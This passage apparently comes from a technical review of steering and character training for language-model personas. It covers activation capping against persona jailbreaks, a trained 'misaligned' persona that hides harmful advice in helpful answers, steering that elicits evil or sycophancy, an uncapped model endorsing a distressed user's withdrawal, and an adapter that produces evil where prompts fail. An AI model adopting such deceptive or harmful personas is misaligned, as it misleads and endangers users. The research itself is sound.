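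Zeng and colleagues looked for the same patterns across 53 traits, from empathy in a clinician to resourcefulness in an AI agent. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 on it and steering added no more than 10 points, and steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. They called the rest intractable. Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural ones and 1 intractable one. Excluding evil, gpt-oss-20b had 18 steerable traits, 29 natural ones and 5 intractable ones. Steering raised scores most for hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy, while all nine traits of a good AI agent were natural in both models.

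From this, Zeng and colleagues conclude that persona vectors are more useful for studying what training has done to a model than for controlling it. They also asked a psychologist who had not seen the results to mark each of the 17 clinical traits as desirable or undesirable, and all six traits that were natural in both models were among the seven marked desirable. However, a natural trait is mainly one with a high score before any steering, and a judge can measure that from text alone. The test design also partly explains the finding that steering mostly brings out unusual traits, because a trait that starts at 90 has little room to rise and the researchers tried only positive strengths. *PERSONA*'s result for calmness shows that a vector can control a default trait by weakening it.

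### The Assistant Axis and activation capping

Lu and colleagues used the same subtraction to find a direction for the default character as a whole. For each of their 275 roles, the model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They kept the replies in which a judge found the model fully in character, averaged the activations for each role, and computed

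Assistant Axis = (mean activation of the default Assistant) − (mean of all the role vectors)

Steering away from the Assistant end made models lose their usual identity. When Qwen 3 32B was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the company that built it. With moderate steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

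Lu and colleagues also used the axis to track the models' character through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, measuring their position at each reply. The models stayed near the Assistant end while they helped with code and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message predicted the position of the next reply fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly (0.10). Drift along the axis therefore seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on a gradual build-up over the conversation.

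A low reading on the axis suggests a higher risk of harmful answers but doesn't guarantee them. When a model had played a role in the first turn and then received a harmful request, its position on the axis had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon prompt produced more harmful answers.

A constant push towards the Assistant would change every reply, including those that needed no correction. Activation capping acts only when the reading falls below a threshold τ. With v as the axis scaled to length 1, the rule is

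h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the dot product, the same reading as before. If it is above τ, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If it is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ, so the "cap" sets a lower limit on the reading. Suppose the direction in the three-number example were the Assistant Axis and τ were 1.33. The activation (1, 3, 1), with a reading of 0.33, would move to (1.67, 2.67, 1.67), while (3, 2, 3), with a reading of 3.33, would not change.

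Lu and colleagues set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of readings from their role-play data, which is close to the average reading for the ordinary Assistant. Capping one layer had too little effect, so they capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested these settings on 1,100 prompts that use a persona to get round safety training. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

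This is the best evidence that steering can protect a model's character without making the model less capable. However, Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the reported result is somewhat inflated. Without steering, the prompts also succeeded 65% to 88% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the replies harmful.

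In one replayed conversation, a simulated user told Llama about withdrawing from other people and then about wanting to leave the world behind. The uncapped model endorsed the idea, but with capping and the same user messages, it identified signs of serious distress and encouraged the user to seek contact with others.

Capping can only preserve a character the model already has, so a company that wants a sardonic assistant would have to create that character some other way. Capping might also weaken harmless role-play, because the axis measures distance from the Assistant rather than harm. None of the four benchmarks tests role-play.

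### Adding and subtracting traits

If traits are directions, adding their vectors should combine them. *PERSONA* tested this with a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, rewritten as scenarios so that a judge could rate the model's behaviour instead of its description of itself. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness, while subtracting the compassionate vector instead of adding it lowered agreeableness and kept extraversion high. For most traits, the strength of a single vector correlated with the resulting score at above 0.9.

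The comparison with other methods used PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions for each Big Five trait. A method has to produce both the high and the low end of the trait, and the two scores add up to at most 10. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Trait | One-adjective prompt | Detailed prompt | Steering (*PERSONA*) | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9.72 | 9.68 | 9.69 | 9.87 |
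| Conscientiousness | 9.24 | 9.24 | 9.26 | 9.23 |
| Extraversion | 9.50 | 9.46 | 9.45 | 9.86 |
| Neuroticism | 7.18 | 9.54 | 9.79 | 9.42 |
| Openness | 6.31 | 9.21 | 9.81 | 9.66 |
| Average | 8.39 | 9.43 | 9.60 | 9.61 |

On average, steering almost matches fine-tuning with a rank-8 LoRA adapter, and it needs no training. Its large lead over the simple prompt comes entirely from neuroticism and openness, since a single adjective did as well as the vector on the other three traits. A detailed prompt, with a model-written description of the trait, closes most of the gap and leaves steering ahead by 0.17. The table is therefore good evidence that steering can match fine-tuning for broad traits in a small model, but weak evidence that it beats a carefully written prompt.

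*PERSONA* also varied the persona within a conversation. Before each reply, the model reads its character's description and the user's message, then proposes a strength between −2 and 2 for each trait. The software ignores strengths from −0.5 to 0.5, multiplies each remaining trait's vector by its strength and adds the results together. In one scenario, the owner of a food truck is invited to join a local association while the queue keeps growing. The unsteered model wrote a composed answer about managing its time, while the steered one sounded flustered. Across 800 such scenarios, a judge preferred the steered replies 73% to 91% of the time, depending on the model.

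Accuracy on MMLU changed by at most one percentage point under this system. However, the model proposed strengths near zero for these questions, so it was hardly steered, and the result is only weak evidence about how much steering harms performance.

Vector arithmetic works less well for arbitrary combinations. Even in *PERSONA*'s set the vectors overlap, with nervous and careless, for example, pointing in somewhat similar directions. Zeng and colleagues applied all 171 pairs of 19 general traits to Qwen3-8B, with each vector at a strength of 2.5. For some pairs of steerable traits, both scores fell more than 20 points below what each vector had achieved alone. This never happened when the model already showed one of the two traits by default. Two vectors at 2.5 are a large intervention, so lower strengths might combine better, but it isn't safe to assume that an untested mixture of traits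 will work.

### Steering at three attention heads

The main drawback of steering is that strong settings make the text incoherent. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence collapses sooner and more steeply when a vector is used to force an extreme trait on a model than when it is used to suppress one. They suspected that the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, was the wrong place to intervene, because a vector computed from it may contain much that is unrelated to the persona.

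To find where the persona first appears, they computed difference-in-means vectors at the input and output of every attention and MLP block. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply at the attention block of layer 20 and then stayed almost constant. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sharp turn came at layer 14.

An attention part consists of several heads, which process earlier tokens in parallel and whose outputs add up to the output of the whole part. Izawa and colleagues scored each head by the dot product of its persona vector with the vector of the whole part. Heads 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen and heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama scored highest for all six personas. Adding a vector at any of these heads strengthened the traits. Setting the outputs of Qwen's three heads to zero sharply reduced the persona requested in the prompt but left coherence, knowledge and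 instruction following intact.

To compare places to steer, they measured the average trait score each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For a humorous persona in Qwen, the score was 17.8 when steering the residual stream after the MLP, 28.9 when steering the whole attention output, and 60.7 when steering only the three heads. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

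Llama's three exceptions were the attempts to make it more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. For hallucination, steering the heads scored 38.5, while steering the residual stream after the attention part scored 56.3. Amplifying these traits through the heads also sometimes reduced accuracy on knowledge and instruction-following tests more than steering the residual stream did. It seems that a few heads control much of a model's manner, while harmful behaviour also involves other parts. In two larger models, of 12 and 30 billion parameters, such heads were spread over several layers, so they may be concentrated in one layer only in small models.

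### Steering that imitates a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte asked why an ordinary steering vector so often does worse than a prompt. A persona prompt is itself a way of changing activations, and the change can be computed exactly. Take a reply that the model wrote under the persona prompt, run it through the model with and without that prompt, and subtract:

Δ = h(with the persona prompt) − h(without it)

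For a sycophantic persona, this difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. An ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard at every token, so it disturbs tokens that the prompt would barely affect.

Their replacement keeps a single direction z for each trait but lets the strength vary with the activation:

h′ = h + α λ(h) z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

The vector w and the number b act as a small detector that sets how strongly to steer at each token. Training adjusts w, b and z to bring the steered activations as close as possible to those the prompt produces, using only replies in which the prompt succeeded. The method therefore now requires training, although the model's own weights stay fixed.

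Comparing trait scores alone would favour whichever method damages the text most, so Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted α until the steered text was exactly as coherent as the prompted text. The table gives the average trait score at equal coherence for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
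| Ordinary difference-in-means vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained to imitate the prompt, one layer, strength varies by token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained to imitate the prompt, all layers, constant strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained to imitate the prompt, all layers, strength varies by token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The standard recipe does very badly. If the user accepts text with a coherence of 80, its scores rise to 46.1, 49.8 and 74.8, but the fully trained version then reaches 98.6, 99.2 and 96.8. Varying the strength by token helps a great deal when steering a single layer. It makes little difference when steering all layers, where constant vectors do nearly as well, and better on the smallest model. Most of the final gain therefore seems to come from training and from steering every layer, and less from varying the strength by token, the feature that motivated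 the design.

The best version beats the prompt on all three models, though by less than a point on the larger Llama. Steering trained to imitate a prompt can outperform it because the training data leave out the prompt's failures. Steering works less well for exact instructions. On a test of formatting rules, Gemma-2-9B followed the rules 85.7% of the time when prompted and 71.9% with the best of these steering methods. Some of the rules contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single direction can't express. Using steering and the prompt together raised the figure to 93.1%.

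### Setting the intensity: classifier-free guidance and DIAL

A vector trained on successful replies learns what the full persona looks like, but nothing in its training shows it a persona at half strength. *DIAL* (2026), published in October, addresses this with a technique from image generation called classifier-free guidance. The model computes the probability of the next token twice, once from the request alone and once with the persona description added. Guidance combines the two:

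π_α(token) ∝ π_base(token)^(1−α) × π_prompted(token)^α

The formula gives the unprompted model at α = 0 and the prompted model at α = 1. Values in between weaken the persona, and values above 1 exaggerate it. Suppose the next word can only be "fine" or "splendid", and a cheerful persona raises the probability of "splendid" from 20% to 50%. The formula then gives "splendid" a probability of 33% at α = 0.5 and 80% at α = 2.

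Guidance needs no steering vector, but it requires the full probabilities at every token and running the model twice. On Gemma-2-9B, this slowed text generation to between 41% and 86% of the normal rate, depending on how many requests the server handled at once. *DIAL* trains a small adapter to produce a similar effect in one pass. The adapter takes the persona description and the requested level as input and edits the activations at a single layer, whereas LoRA alters the weight matrices.

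During training, the steered model writes a reply to the bare request at some level between 0.5 and 2. The guidance formula gives the probabilities an ideally steered model would have at each token, and training moves the model's own probabilities closer to them. This requires only instructions and requests, not example replies or a judge. One adapter learned all 98,625 instructions in the training set, 584 of which were personas, so it can take a new persona as a sentence of text. The other methods compute or train something for each trait.

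For every token, the adapter chooses a direction u of length 1 and a threshold τ(α), and the edit begins with

h_new = h + max(τ(α) − ⟨u, h⟩, 0) · u

Activation capping is the same operation, except that Lu and colleagues fix the direction and threshold in advance. A second step rescales the vector, because activations that grow too long can harm coherence. The steered model runs at 96% to 99% of its normal speed.

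*DIAL* tested the adapter on seven personas left out of its training, including evil, humorous and apathetic. Each cell below gives the average persona score, followed by coherence.

| Model | Prompt | *DIAL*, α = 1 | *DIAL*, α = 2 | Prompt and *DIAL*, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.6 / 84.2 | 75.8 / 85.9 | 90.9 / 73.9 | 94.2 / 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9 / 86.4 | 38.2 / 86.2 | 53.6 / 69.8 | 92.4 / 75.7 |
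| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9 / 89.2 | 64.4 / 86.7 | 84.8 / 69.5 | 84.9 / 83.8 |
| Phi-4-14B | 64.9 / 91.5 | 46.5 / 90.4 | 80.8 / 72.4 | 78.2 / 80.6 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 88.9 / 68.4 | 65.3 / 74.0 | 84.9 / 54.4 | 91.7 / 57.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 86.9 / 78.2 | 48.3 / 81.5 | 86.7 / 44.7 | 90.8 / 67.1 |

For a persona at full strength, the prompt is the better choice on all six models. The adapter matches or exceeds the prompt's persona score only when its text is far less coherent, and at similar coherence its persona score is much lower. This differs from Heyman and Vandeputte's result, probably because they trained on each trait separately and steered every layer, whereas *DIAL* edits one layer and wasn't trained on these personas. Combining the adapter with a prompt raises the persona score on every model but always makes the text somewhat less coherent.

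The adapter can also produce a persona that a prompt can't. Phi-4-14B scored 0 for evil however the prompt presented the trait, and 24.4 with the adapter alone at α = 2. That score is still low, but it suggests that refusals may not be enough to prevent bad personas.

The adapter's main advantage over prompting is at intermediate levels. *DIAL* compared it with a prompt that stated the level as a number and explained that 0 meant ignoring the instruction and 2 meant following it as strongly as possible. On Gemma-2-9B, the persona score was 91.0 when the prompt set the level to 0.5 and 92.8 when it set the level to 2. With the adapter, the score rose from 30.6 to 90.9. Changing the level stated in the prompt moved the score by at most 6.6 points on any of the six models. A persona description is already an instruction to display the trait fully, and one extra sentence about degree may not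 be enough to weaken it.

Serapio-García and colleagues had much more success with graded adjectives, but some of their models were far larger, and they measured mostly questionnaire answers. *DIAL* tried words from "very slightly" to "extremely" in a separate test, where Gemma-2-9B had to work a given concept into its replies. These words changed the concept score by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the adapter changed it by 1.2 to 1.4.

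Even so, the same adapter level affects some traits much more than others. At α = 0.5, Gemma scored 78.3 for humour but only 0.2 for evil. At α = 1, it scored 82.7 for evil but only 24.9 for apathy. A user who wants a moderately apathetic character has to find the right setting by trial.

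## The case for training the weights: making the persona the model's default

A prompted persona lasts only while the prompt is in place, and a steered one only while software edits the activations. Without the prompt or the edits, the model returns to the ordinary Assistant. A fine-tuned model answers in the new character even when its only input is a user's question.

Supporters of training think making the persona the model's default is more than a convenience. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compare the difference between prompting and training to the difference between an actor's behaviour onstage and offstage. When a prompted model stops playing its persona, it goes back to the Assistant, as an actor goes back to an ordinary manner after a performance. On this view, someone who wants an assistant to stay candid under pressure should change its default.

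A trained persona also takes up no space in the prompt, and once a developer has added an adapter's BA to the weight matrix, the model needs no more compute to run than before. But the training itself requires compute, and a developer who dislikes one trait usually has to train again.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI both train character into their assistants. Anthropic describes the character it intends in a published constitution for Claude, and OpenAI lists the behaviour it wants in its published Model Spec, but neither company has published its full training method. According to Maiya and colleagues, Anthropic's method builds on Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and compares answers using written principles, so people do not have to rate each answer.

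RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* (2026) describes character training as ordinary post-training aimed more narrowly at the language and habits of a model's replies. Developers remove stock phrases such as "Certainly" from the training data, produce synthetic examples of the manner they want, and make small changes to a model's personality over time. Public evaluations often don't cover these changes. In mid-2026, the lecture described the subject as largely unexplored in the public literature.

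*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* as showing that behaviour can carry over better to new situations when a model learns the values behind it as well as examples. But outsiders cannot retrain Claude with and without its constitution, so most of the evidence they can check comes from open models.

### The Open Character Training recipe

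Maiya and colleagues published the first open implementation of character training in November 2025. They trained the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to have each of 11 personas. Most personas were defined by their manner, such as sarcastic, poetic or remorseful. Three were defined by their values: a "loving" persona, a "flourishing" one that tells hard truths and puts humanity's good first, and a "misaligned" one that hides harmful advice in seemingly helpful answers.

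The first step is to write a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The constitution for the humorous persona includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Maiya and colleagues wrote the constitutions by hand and revised them after testing early models.

In the second step, distillation, a stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acts as the teacher. Its system prompt contains the constitution and a warning not to mention its traits. The software also writes the first words of the teacher's private reasoning, so that it starts by considering how to express the character. The student, for example Llama, answers the same questions without a persona. Each training example contains a question, the teacher's answer in character and the student's plain answer. It leaves out the constitution, so the student has to learn to answer in character without it.

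Some questions come from a general collection of chat prompts. For the rest, the researchers wrote several questions for each statement in the constitution and had another model produce more like them. These targeted questions let the student learn the character from far fewer examples.

### Direct preference optimisation, with an example

Supervised fine-tuning would use only the teacher's answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the student's plain answers, as examples of what to move away from. For a question x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss that training tries to reduce is

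loss = −log σ( β × [gain(y₁) − gain(y₂)] )

gain(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, so an answer's gain is how much its log-probability has risen. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. Maiya and colleagues used β = 0.1.

Suppose a user asks for help with a late tax return. In this invented example, the student gives the teacher's humorous answer a log-probability of −120 and its own plain answer −60:

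| | Humorous answer | Plain answer | Difference in gains | × 0.1 | σ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −120 | −60 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| After some training | −110 | −70 | 10 − (−10) = 20 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The loss has fallen by about four fifths, although the plain answer is still much more probable than the humorous one. DPO measures change from the starting model, so the loss can fall without the preferred answer becoming the more probable one. The pair's influence on training is proportional to 1 − σ, which falls from 0.50 to 0.12 as the student begins to learn the preference.

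The loss would be the same if the humorous answer fell to −125 and the plain one to −85, since the difference in gains would still be 20. The student would then have learned to avoid its old style without becoming more likely to write in the new one. Maiya and colleagues add a second term that directly rewards a higher probability for the teacher's answer, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model at each token.

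Using pairs should largely cancel out the topic, as subtraction does for a steering vector. But here the two answers come from different models, and the loss does not separate the humour from the other differences between them. The student can therefore also learn GLM's vocabulary, length and layout.

### Self-reflection and self-conversation

In the third step, the student generates its own training data. Maiya and colleagues gave the distilled model ten prompts, including requests for a diary entry, a letter to an earlier version of itself and a Wikipedia-style biography. They sampled 1,000 answers to each prompt, for a total of 10,000 self-reflections per persona. In one example, the Llama model with the nonchalant persona wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

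The model also held 2,000 conversations with itself, each ten turns long. The software swapped the two roles after every turn, so the model always wrote as the assistant. In half of them, the model was free to discuss anything, and in the other half the prompt invited it to reflect on itself. Shorter conversations lacked variety, and longer ones often became too obscure to follow.

Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts is meant to fill in details of the character that the constitution left out. Both training steps used rank-64 LoRA adapters, and the researchers merged the two adapters at the end. In one example, the original Llama answered a request for a haiku by writing about snow and moonlight. The humorous version still wrote about snowflakes and winter after distillation, but after introspection it compared its thoughts to popcorn.

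### Asking the models to drop the role

To test whether the new character had become the default, Maiya and colleagues had each model answer 500 new questions, then repeated the questions with one of eight instructions to break character, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A small classifier predicted from each answer which of the 11 personas the model had. They scored the classifier by F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

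Prompted personas often reverted to the generic helpful assistant. Activation steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma, but it did poorly on Qwen. Character training had the highest average across the models, and the full training procedure did better than distillation alone.

The meaning of this result depends on the instruction. When the user asks a model to respond as it normally would, a trained model that stays sarcastic is following the instruction, because sarcasm is now normal for it. This is direct evidence that training changed the default. However, another of the eight instructions is a polite request for a neutral tone, which a user might have good reason to make. A trained model that stays sarcastic after that request has become harder to control than a prompted model that correctly complies. A high score is therefore desirable for values that users should not be able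 to switch off, such as honesty, but much less desirable for a manner of speaking.

A second test shows more clearly what introspection adds. The original model answered a question in its usual style. The trained model then received that conversation with the message "Tell me more," and had to return to its own character even though the previous reply was out of character.

| F1 on the second reply | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
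|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The gain is large on all three models. But introspection also more than doubled the amount of training, adding about 8 million tokens to the 6 million used for distillation. A model given 8 million more tokens of ordinary in-character answers would have made a better comparison.

*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), an unsigned and unfinished draft, offers a clue about what a model learns from introspection. It covers 134 traits, each trained into Qwen3.5-4B with a version of the same recipe. The adapters from the introspection step all shared one direction, which made up 15% of each adapter's squared size. When only this direction was added to the original model, the model described its own feelings instead of giving advice such as a list of possible messages.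 First-person replies in character rose from 0 to 46%.

Some of the benefit of introspection may therefore come from a general habit of speaking as a character, whichever character that is. This habit does not seem to explain the whole benefit, because the full procedure also moved the intended trait further than preference training alone did in 8 of 10 comparisons.

### Coherence and the choice of traits

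Maiya and colleagues also asked a judge which of two answers was more coherent, given the persona each was supposed to show. They kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the fully trained model won.

| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 89.2 | 93.4 | 56.5 |
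| Activation steering | 78.4 | 94.4 | 82.1 |
| Distillation only | 77.0 | 75.4 | 87.9 |

On Gemma, the result against prompting is close to a tie, given its standard error of 6.2 points. Maiya and colleagues had noticed that Gemma exaggerated less than the other two models when prompted. The margins on those two are wide, but the judge was GLM 4.5 Air, the teacher whose answers the trained models were trained to imitate. It may well give higher scores to text that resembles its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest using human raters and other judges.

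The steering baseline was also rough. It edited about three quarters of the layers, at strengths the researchers chose by hand (0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma). They count this tuning as a drawback of steering, because the same training recipe worked on all three models. But one steered answer, with long runs of capital letters and hyphens, suggests the strength was too high. Heyman and Vandeputte's trained vectors would have been a stronger baseline.

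A third experiment measured which traits the models choose. A system prompt offered the model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The judge guessed the choice from the answer. After 25,000 contests, the researchers ranked the traits by Elo score, the rating system used in chess.

The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. This convergence is less surprising given that all three models had learned from the same teacher. The models also became less likely to choose opposing traits, such as arrogance, which the constitutions do not discuss. This fits the idea that training selects a whole character rather than only reinforcing a list of statements.

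### Does character training reduce capability?

Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training has little or no effect on general capability, except where the persona calls for bad answers. Their results only partly support this. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost on five multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
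|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, flourishing | −3.0 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| Llama, loving | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| Llama, misaligned | −11.8 | −3.8 | −4.1 | −17.3 | −13.5 |
| Qwen, flourishing | −6.8 | +10.7 | +1.2 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| Qwen, loving | −7.3 | +10.5 | +0.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen, misaligned | −19.1 | +7.7 | −1.0 | −6.3 | −0.6 |
| Gemma, flourishing | +0.6 | +1.5 | +6.0 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
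| Gemma, loving | +2.7 | +3.4 | +5.3 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| Gemma, misaligned | −8.1 | +0.6 | +3.7 | −9.7 | −3.8 |

The misaligned persona's losses are expected, since its constitution calls for plausible advice that misleads. Qwen's losses on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to popular misconceptions, are harder to explain. Its score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing persona, which is described as offering hard truths, and to 47.4 with the loving one. Each score has a standard error of a little over one point, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

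Qwen's gain of more than 10 points on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, is just as odd, because learning to be loving should not teach a model to resolve pronouns. As with Llama's MMLU scores under persona prompts, a change in which answers the model tends to pick can change the score even if its knowledge stays the same. This may also explain part of the TruthfulQA loss. Llama's small losses on all five tests with both benign personas look more like a slight general loss of ability, but the standard error on MMLU is over three points, too large to confirm a loss of that size.

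The table therefore rules out a collapse in capability from benign personas, but not a smaller loss. Maiya and colleagues point out that it also has no tests of programming, long tasks or creative writing.

### Training a precise disposition

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested whether character training could instil something more exact than a tone of voice. They wanted a model to avoid risk to a specified degree, which they defined with a utility function for an amount of money x in dollars:

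u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

Under this function, a coin flip between $100 and nothing is worth −100 × ln(0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5), or about $38. An agent with these preferences would take a certain $40 over the flip, but not a certain $37. It would also prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5, because it is only moderately risk-averse.

Their training method uses a frozen copy of the student as the teacher, instead of a separate model. The student answers an open-ended question without the constitution. The copy, which has the constitution in its system prompt, then computes the probability of each token in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's, so the student learns to behave as if the constitution were always in its prompt. The student writes the training text in its own style, so it avoids copying another model's habits.

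Dhoot and colleagues wrote 12 versions of the constitution and trained two Qwen and two Gemma models of 9 to 31 billion parameters. All four models followed the constitution about equally well when it was given as a prompt. After training, the Gemma models followed it nearly as well as they had when prompted, while the Qwen models improved early and then levelled off well below their prompted level. The Gemma models hardly changed during the first 2 million tokens or so, so a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that the method failed.

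Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than procedures beginning with "Whenever" on all four models. Adding worked examples of gambles usually made the result worse. Dhoot and colleagues explain the first finding with the persona selection model, in which an "I am" statement is evidence about a character, whereas a procedure applies only to the situation it mentions. This also supports writing constitutions in the first person, as Open Character Training does.

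The main argument for training a character is that it should carry over to situations missing from the training data. Dhoot and colleagues compared their character-trained models with others trained directly on answers to the benchmark's multiple-choice gambles. When they changed the form of the questions, for instance by making the decision one part of a larger task, the best character-trained Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the benchmark-trained models. But among the Gemma models, the benchmark-trained versions did as well or better. The 90% and 95% are also the best results from 12 versions, so a typical constitution would have done worse.

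The trained character was less exact than its definition. On gambles close to the point of indifference, the largest Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious every time, so it had learned the trait without learning the right degree of it. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which nobody had intended.

Nor does training fix a character for good. Khursheed and colleagues found that later reinforcement learning could override it by rewarding the opposite behaviour.

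### Scaling, inverting and adding adapters

A fully trained persona has no setting for adjusting the strength of a trait such as cheerfulness. Scaling an adapter provides one, and a user can also add several adapters together. *Personality Vector* (2025) applied this idea to the Big Five by fine-tuning a model for each trait and combining the resulting weight changes. *Persona Cartography* (Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2026) combined the idea with Open Character Training on six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

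They trained ten adapters for each model, one to amplify and one to suppress each Big Five trait. They also changed the recipe by having the teacher, GLM, write both answers in every pair, one at the high end of the trait and one at the low end. GLM's habits should then appear in both answers and largely cancel out. Baines and colleagues found that this gave cleaner adapters, with less overlap between traits.

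A user can then set the personality with ordinary matrix arithmetic:

W_new = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂ + …

Each number s sets the strength of one adapter, and a negative value inverts it. For a matrix small enough to write out, with a semicolon between rows, suppose that

W = [2, 0; 1, 1]

Extraversion amplifier: B₁A₁ = [0.1, 0.2; 0.2, 0.4]

Conscientiousness suppressor: B₂A₂ = [0.3, 0; −0.1, 0]

Applying both adapters at full strength gives an outgoing, careless model with W_new = [2.4, 0.2; 1.1, 1.4]. Subtracting the first adapter alone gives [1.9, −0.2; 0.8, 0.6], which should make the model more reserved. The user has to scale the product BA, because multiplying both B and A by −1 leaves the product unchanged.

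Although the adapters' weights add up exactly, their effects on behaviour may not, because a model's layers do not respond in proportion to changes. In Baines and colleagues' tests, the effects came close to adding up. A Llama model with both of these adapters scored nearly the same on extraversion and conscientiousness as models with one adapter each. The other three traits were harder to predict. Each adapter shifted its own trait most, but usually shifted others too.

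The results in the draft on 134 traits are less favourable. Across ten mixtures, the behaviour differed from the additive prediction by a median of 53% of the predicted change, about two and a half times what noise in the judge would produce. The work used a single small model and different traits, and it is still a draft, so its results should be treated with caution. Still, they suggest that a mixture should be tested before it is relied on, as with combinations of steering vectors.

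Applying adapters too strongly can also lower a model's scores. Baines and colleagues applied five adapters at once to Llama 3.1 8B and found little loss on MMLU while the strengths added up to no more than about 2. Above that total, losses became more likely. Larger models tolerated stronger settings.

### Drift, frustration and a control that was not neutral

Supporters of training expect a persona in the weights to outlast one in a prompt because a growing conversation cannot dilute it. Baines and colleagues tried to lower Llama's openness in 15-turn conversations. A system prompt lowered it at first, but the score drifted back to its usual level. The score stayed low with both the adapter and activation capping, and the adapter's replies were slightly more coherent. The three methods started at different strengths, and each had only 20 conversations, so the test shows that the adapter's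 effect lasts but not that the adapter is better than capping.

A second experiment addressed an existing fault in Gemma 3 27B. When the model cannot solve a problem, it expresses increasing frustration, to the point of writing in capitals and begging for help. Baines and colleagues gave it impossible problems over eight turns. Adapters that suppressed neuroticism reduced the frustration, and those that amplified neuroticism increased it. Inverting an amplifying adapter had an effect similar to using a suppressing one, which is good evidence that these adapters capture an axis running from low to high neuroticism.

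Baines and colleagues also trained a control adapter with the same procedure, but its constitution told the model not to vary on any of the five traits. This adapter should not have changed behaviour, but it also changed Gemma's frustration. On Llama, it changed how often the model apologised after a user wrongly told it that it had made a mistake, by almost as much as the agreeableness adapter did.

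A researcher who compared the agreeableness adapter only with the original Llama would therefore attribute to agreeableness a change that the training procedure can produce by itself. The change may occur because a constitution that asks for moderation itself creates an unusual character, or because of the general first-person voice that introspection seems to teach. Maiya and colleagues had no such control, so some of the changes they attribute to their personas may have come from the procedure.

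### First-Order Steering: from a weight change to an activation edit

Baines and colleagues also found that they could reduce their adapters from rank 64 to rank 1 and keep most of the effect. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a, so the adapter changes a matrix's output from Wh to

Wh + (a·h) b

The adapter adds a fixed direction b, with a strength that depends on the current activation. This is very similar to Heyman and Vandeputte's form of steering, except that an adapter does it at many places in the model at once, so training weights and steering activations are more alike than their names suggest.

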